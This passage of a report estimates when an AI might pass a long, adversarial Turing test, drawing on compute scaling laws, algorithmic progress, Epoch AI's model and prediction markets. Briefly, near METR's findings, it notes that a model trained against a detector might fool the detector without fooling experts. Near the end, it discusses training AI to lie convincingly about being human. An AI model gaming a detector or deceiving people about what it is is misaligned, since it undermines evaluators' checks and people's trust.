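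The size of the problem depends on w, the synthetic share of the training data. If p is the distribution of human text and q is the generator's distribution, the best predictor of the mixture is (1 − w)p + wq. Under the 2022 law, making up the shortage of human text for s = 10 would require w to be about 99.7%, so the new model would be almost as far from human text as the generator is. If the generator only just met the limit for s = 53, the new model would have a reducible loss of about 0.06, five times the limit for s = 10.

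Developers can do better than mixing synthetic and human text. They could teach facts and reasoning with synthetic text first and finish with human text, or they could use a detector to discard drafts that sound like a machine. But information about how people write still has to come from human text or human judgments, which are scarce.

Synthetic data also makes training compute harder to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its data. For a first attempt at the Turing test, it should, because someone has to perform that computation. Generating 10^17 tokens with the 2-trillion-parameter model for s = 53 would take another 4 × 10^29 FLOP, about 80 times what Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days.

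### How fast algorithms improve

All the requirements above assume the methods of 2022. Better model designs, training procedures and choices of data have since made each operation go further. Researchers disagree widely about the rate, with estimates of about 3 times a year, about 6, and 16 to 60. Over four years, the difference becomes enormous:

| Gain per year | Gain over four years | Effective compute of a 10^27 FLOP run, in 2022 terms |
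|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 8 × 10^28 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 10^30 |
| 16 | 66,000 | 7 × 10^31 |
| 60 | 13 million | 10^34 |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a run of Astra's estimated size falls short of the refit's requirement for s = 10 by a factor of about 12. At a factor of 6 it meets that requirement, and at 60 it also exceeds the 2022 law's requirement. These comparisons cover only compute. A method that reduces the compute needed for training without helping the model learn more from each token does not ease the shortage of text.

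The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest compares how much compute successive language models needed to reach the same loss on text. The others use benchmark scores, and the highest measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability that an earlier model has already shown. Matching an ability may be easier than achieving it first, for instance because the later model can be trained on the earlier one's output. The Direct Approach defines its threshold by loss, so the lowest estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, is the most relevant. It is still an extrapolation, because the models behind it had much higher losses than passing a strong test would require.

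Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that Epoch AI found the price of running a model that achieves a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Depending on the milestone, Epoch AI has found that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. These declines also reflect cheaper chips and smaller models, so they don't show how fast the compute required for training is falling.

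Benchmark gains are a poor guide to how human a model sounds. Epoch AI warns in its compute-based framework that efficiency gains on one narrow task overstate general progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results carry over badly even to research work inside AI companies. Conversation resembles most benchmarks less than that work does. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in five-minute games and worse than Llama 3 70B at imitating Reddit threads.

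The detection results of Desai and colleagues also suggest that current models write differently from people. Under the normal approximation, a judge needs about 0.016 nats of evidence per token to recognise machine-written documents as reliably as Gemini 4 Carbon did, which is more than the 0.0115 allowed for s = 10. However, a model with a good persona might do better in conversation.

AI may be speeding up the improvement in methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no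 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard to check. The estimated speed-up also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike judging whether a reply sounds human. A developer could instead train a model to improve its score on a detector, but the model might learn to fool that detector without fooling an expert.

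### Compute that does not lower the loss

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which shapes its behaviour afterwards. Post-training now includes much more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques can match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to get the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

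Cutting pretraining compute moves a model further from a threshold defined by pretraining loss. Under the 2022 law, a tenfold cut raises the reducible loss by a factor of 10^0.154, or 1.43, so the same judge needs about 30% less text to recognise the model. GPT-5 could therefore be better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics but worse at predicting what people write. Splitting a fixed compute budget equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning halves the pretraining compute, which raises the reducible loss by only 11%. The larger problem is that reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so its pretraining loss no longer describes the text that a judge sees.

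Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. More inference capacity doesn't lower pretraining loss, but it makes it cheaper for a machine to reason privately or write several drafts during the interview. If reasoning halves the judge's evidence, it reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 90, as calculated earlier. That equals almost three years of growth in the largest runs at fivefold a year.

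## Forecast dates and what they rest on

Turning a compute requirement into a date takes a starting point and a growth rate. The largest training run with a published estimate, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that continues,

years after mid-2025 ≈ ln( requirement / (5 × 10^26) ) / ln 5

With s = 10, the running example requires 2 × 10^32 FLOP under the 2022 law, which is 400,000 times Grok 4's compute. Eight years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by about 390,000, so a training run of that size would happen around mid-2033.

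That date ignores better algorithms. Suppose that efficiency has improved threefold every year since the start of 2022, the lowest of the published rates. By mid-2025 this multiplies Grok 4's compute by about 47, to 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2022 terms. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year and reaches the requirement around the end of 2028. The same calculation for other judges gives:

| Slowdown factor and law | Requirement (FLOP, 2022 methods) | Physical growth alone | With a threefold yearly algorithmic gain |
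|---|---|---|---|
| s = 53, refit | 10^26 | Before mid-2025 | Before mid-2025 |
| s = 53, 2022 law | 4 × 10^27 | End of 2026 | Before mid-2025 |
| s = 10, refit | 10^30 | Early 2030 | End of 2026 |
| s = 10, 2022 law | 2 × 10^32 | Mid-2033 | End of 2028 |
| s = 5, 2022 law | 2 × 10^34 | 2036 | 2030 |
| s = 1, 2022 law | 6 × 10^38 | 2042 | 2034 |

The future dates may already be slightly early. On this trend, the largest run of September 2026 would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra probably used about a third of that. If nobody has trained anything larger, the dates for physical growth should be about nine months later and the others about five months later.

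The later dates also assume spending that may never happen. Even if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, the mid-2033 training run would cost about $10 trillion. The end-of-2028 date is easier to believe because it relies heavily on better algorithms and needs a physical run of only about 10^29 FLOP, which would cost less than $40 billion by then. If growth in physical compute slowed to threefold a year from 2027, the 2033 date would slip to 2036, but the end-of-2028 date only to early 2029.

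### Why the slowdown factor moves the date most

Under the 2022 law, halving s multiplies the required compute by 90. This delays the forecast date by 2.8 years if physical compute grows fivefold a year, or by 1.7 years if algorithmic gains raise the growth to 15-fold. Moving from the 85th percentile of Epoch AI's staff poll (s = 290) to the 15th (s = 9.84) multiplies the required compute by more than three billion, which delays the date by nearly 14 years with physical growth alone and by about eight years with the algorithmic gains included.

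Plausible errors in the growth rate matter much less than the uncertainty in s. For s = 10, if physical compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the date moves from mid-2033 to late 2034. If it grows sixfold, the date moves to late 2032. Doubling the algorithmic gain to sixfold a year brings the end-of-2028 date forward to mid-2027. The growth rate is also estimated from actual training runs, whereas the estimates of s come from a poll and from games much shorter than two hours. An experiment that narrowed s to within a factor of two would improve the forecast more than a more precise estimate of compute growth.

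### Epoch's interactive model

Epoch AI's interactive model does a similar calculation thousands of times over with uncertain inputs, although the event it dates is the arrival of transformative AI. It has four parts:

- The compute requirement comes from the Direct Approach, with Epoch's distributions for text length, slowdown factor and scaling law.
- Algorithmic progress starts from a rate measured in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year. A staff poll supplies a correction for other kinds of AI and a ceiling on the total gain.
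- Investment starts at $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and grows roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. It levels off at a ceiling of between 0.014% and 1.5% of gross world product, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level.
- Hardware follows the trend in the speed of leading chips, plus a gain from specialised designs of up to 250-fold. The model also estimates how long a chip stays in use, which is about three years if chips improve by 30% a year and twelve if they stop improving.

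Each simulation draws one value for every uncertain input and then steps through the years. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

algorithmic gain × dollars spent × FLOP per dollar > requirement

In 2023, for example, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar bought about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4.

The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year is 2029, the 10th percentile 2025 and the 90th percentile 2084. The ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress help explain the long tail of late dates. Some simulations draw a compute requirement that is still unmet when both level off. Economic growth and cheaper chips must then close the gap, and in some simulations they don't do so this century. Epoch AI warns that such extrapolations can overstate the chance of especially late dates, and says the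 results are not its authors' all-things-considered view.

A tenth of the simulations put transformative AI in 2025 or earlier, which did not happen, and the forecast's 2029 median still includes them. Discarding them and rescaling the rest makes a small difference, lowering the chance by 2030 from 57% to about 52% and moving the median to about 2030.

Epoch AI revised the model repeatedly between July 2023 and March 2024. It replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the computer-vision figure and fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. In October 2023 it raised its assumed growth in spending, previously between 34% and 91% a year, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. The appendix still lists the older growth rate, so anyone who rebuilt the model from it would get later dates.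 In January 2024 Epoch AI stopped treating arrival by 2100 as certain. Under the earlier convention, the 57% would have been 63%.

The last listed revision came a month before the Chinchilla refit. Convergence Analysis found that the refit makes the forecast earlier in an older version of the program, and by much more if the fit includes the five outlying training runs. Convergence Analysis also varied the text length and slowdown factor in the interactive model. Adjustments that seemed reasonable pushed the median decades later. Adjustments that moved it earlier never took it before 2025, because the model assumes that 10^25 FLOP was not enough.

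The model's target is a scientific paper, not a Turing test, and its median of 2029 is close to the running example's end-of-2028 date mostly by coincidence. With the medians of Epoch's poll, 21,000 tokens and s = 53, the 2022 law gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. Epoch's five-sevenths rescaling, which allows for competence taking less compute than imitation, cuts this to about 4 × 10^31. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it reaches that level in 2028. The running example has a text a tenth as long, a judge who notices five times as much, and no such rescaling, and the effects of these differences nearly cancel.

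### Kokotajlo's and Liu's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI timelines, put both ends of Barnett's central range, 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, into the researcher Tom Davidson's takeoff model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Epoch's model extends past trends, whereas Davidson's also represents the economics behind them, including how partly automated research speeds up further research. Kokotajlo then raised the returns to software, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5, because he considered 2.5 more consistent with the data on algorithmic progress. This narrowed the range to 2027 to 2033.

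Faster software narrows the range of forecast dates. In the default version, raising the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude delays the date by 15 years, which implies that effective compute grows by an average of only about 2.2 times a year over that period. With faster software, the same increase delays the date by six years, which implies nearly sevenfold growth a year. So if AI does speed up its own development, an error in the compute requirement shifts the date by fewer years, and the slowdown factor matters less than in a simple extrapolation. But this depends on algorithms research continuing to produce gains at the higher rate. Kokotajlo's dates, like Epoch's, are also for transformative AI.

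Liu's date of 2133 assumes, by contrast, that nothing improves. If the world spent half its output every year on a GPT scaled up to write papers, and output grew by 2% a year, it would take 110 years to accumulate the required 200 years of global GDP. Liu adds that copying a human brain in software would probably be quicker.

Liu's result depends almost entirely on what he holds fixed. If the compute a dollar buys kept growing at its recent rate of 1.5 times a year, the same absurd level of spending would reach the target in about 2035. Under the refit, the project would take less than two years even if chips got no cheaper. On Liu's own assumptions with s = 10, a model for the two-hour interview would cost only about one year of global GDP, so 2133 should not be read as a forecast for the Turing test.

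### Forecasts without a formula

Forecasting websites collect direct predictions of when AI will pass these tests. For the long, informed, adversarial test, the median date on Metaculus in August 2025 was 10 March 2029. Forecasters gave a 50% probability to a date between August 2026 and September 2033, and 1.3% to a date after 2100. By October the median of 175 forecasters had moved two months later, to 10 May 2029, so it was still about three and a half years away.

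The August forecast gave about a one-in-four chance of a pass by 12 August 2026, and nobody appears to have reported one. Rescaling the remaining probability to 100% moves the median to about 2031. Forecasters would not just rescale, because they have also seen a year of rapid progress in AI and may reasonably think that nobody has tried.

The Kurzweil–Kapor wager runs to the end of 2029, and Kurzweil's rules provide for a final session that year. Any member of the organising committee who wants an earlier session has to find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two earlier sessions. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, name the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Kurzweil Foundation as the charities that could receive the stake. Kurzweil has not tried to win on a weaker test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he rejected the chatbot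 Eugene Goostman's claimed pass in 2014 and expected a long period of dubious claims. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still held to 2029, a date he first gave in 1999, and thought it might be conservative.

Forecasters disagree about Ray Kurzweil's chances of winning his 2029 Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor. Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, is a Metaculus question on which 525 users had given Kurzweil an 85% chance by October 2025. Estimates were much lower on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and in November *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two related markets on the same outcome at 52% and 55%. The odds in Kurzweil's favor were thus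 about 5.7 to 1 on Metaculus and, about a month later, 1.1 to 1 in the lowest Manifold market.

Metaculus users also seem to think the wager is easier to win than the long adversarial test is to pass. Their median date of May 2029 for the adversarial test implies only a little over a 50% chance that an AI will pass it before 2030, compared with 85% for the wager. Both tests involve two-hour conversations, so the gap presumably comes from the expert judges and witnesses in the adversarial test, and perhaps from somebody having promised to hold the wager's test.

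Another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, is on the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test will exist. Its headline date was 2032 in December 2025, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. This date can be misleading because it is a mean, and the market's last option covers 2049 and all later years. One trader noticed that when the headline date was 2031, the options up to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier.

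Even so, a mean of 2046 requires a heavy bet on the last option, 2049 or later. If the other options averaged 2030, the last one would need about 84% of the probability, compared with about 11% in December. No obvious development in AI during those five months would justify such a change. Thin trading or doubts about how the market will be settled seem more likely explanations, especially since traders on Manifold had said they knew of no planned test.

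### Why agreement on 2029 is weak evidence

Epoch's median dates an economic transformation, the Metaculus median dates a reported pass, and the calculation for s = 10 dates a sufficiently large training run. The three dates fall within about a year of each other, but they don't support each other as independent estimates of the same event would. There is no particular reason for the three events to happen in the same year. An AI could transform the economy while experts could still recognise it within minutes. A machine could also pass the test and change little, because it cost too much to run or because regulators kept it out of most jobs.

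The forecasts also share people and sources. Barnett helped develop the Direct Approach and wrote the Metaculus question about the wager. The description of the Manifold market refers traders to a Metaculus question he wrote for its test criteria, and quotes Metaculus' forecasts at the time, an 88% chance for the wager and a median of July 2028. Kokotajlo used Barnett's compute range and commented on a draft of Epoch's model. Many forecasters probably also knew Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 for the Turing test, which is more than a quarter of a century old. Because the forecasts draw on one another, together they should count for little more than one.

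The medians are much closer together than you would expect from their uncertainty. Half of the Metaculus probability in October 2025 was spread over seven years, and the middle 80% of Epoch's distribution covers almost six decades. The calculation in the table gives the end of 2028 only for one choice of judge, scaling law and rate of algorithmic progress. Replacing the 2022 scaling law with the refit, which describes DeepMind's experiments better, moves the date to the end of 2026, so it no longer agrees with the others.

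Finally, even with enough compute, no model will pass until somebody trains it for the test and recruits judges. AI companies have little commercial reason to do this, and they train their models to be honest and helpful rather than to pretend to be human. One Manifold trader argued that Kurzweil should lose his 2002 bet because nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. Another suggested that one side might concede before any test took place. A machine capable of passing in 2027 might therefore not get a chance until 2029, when the bet's rules require a session.
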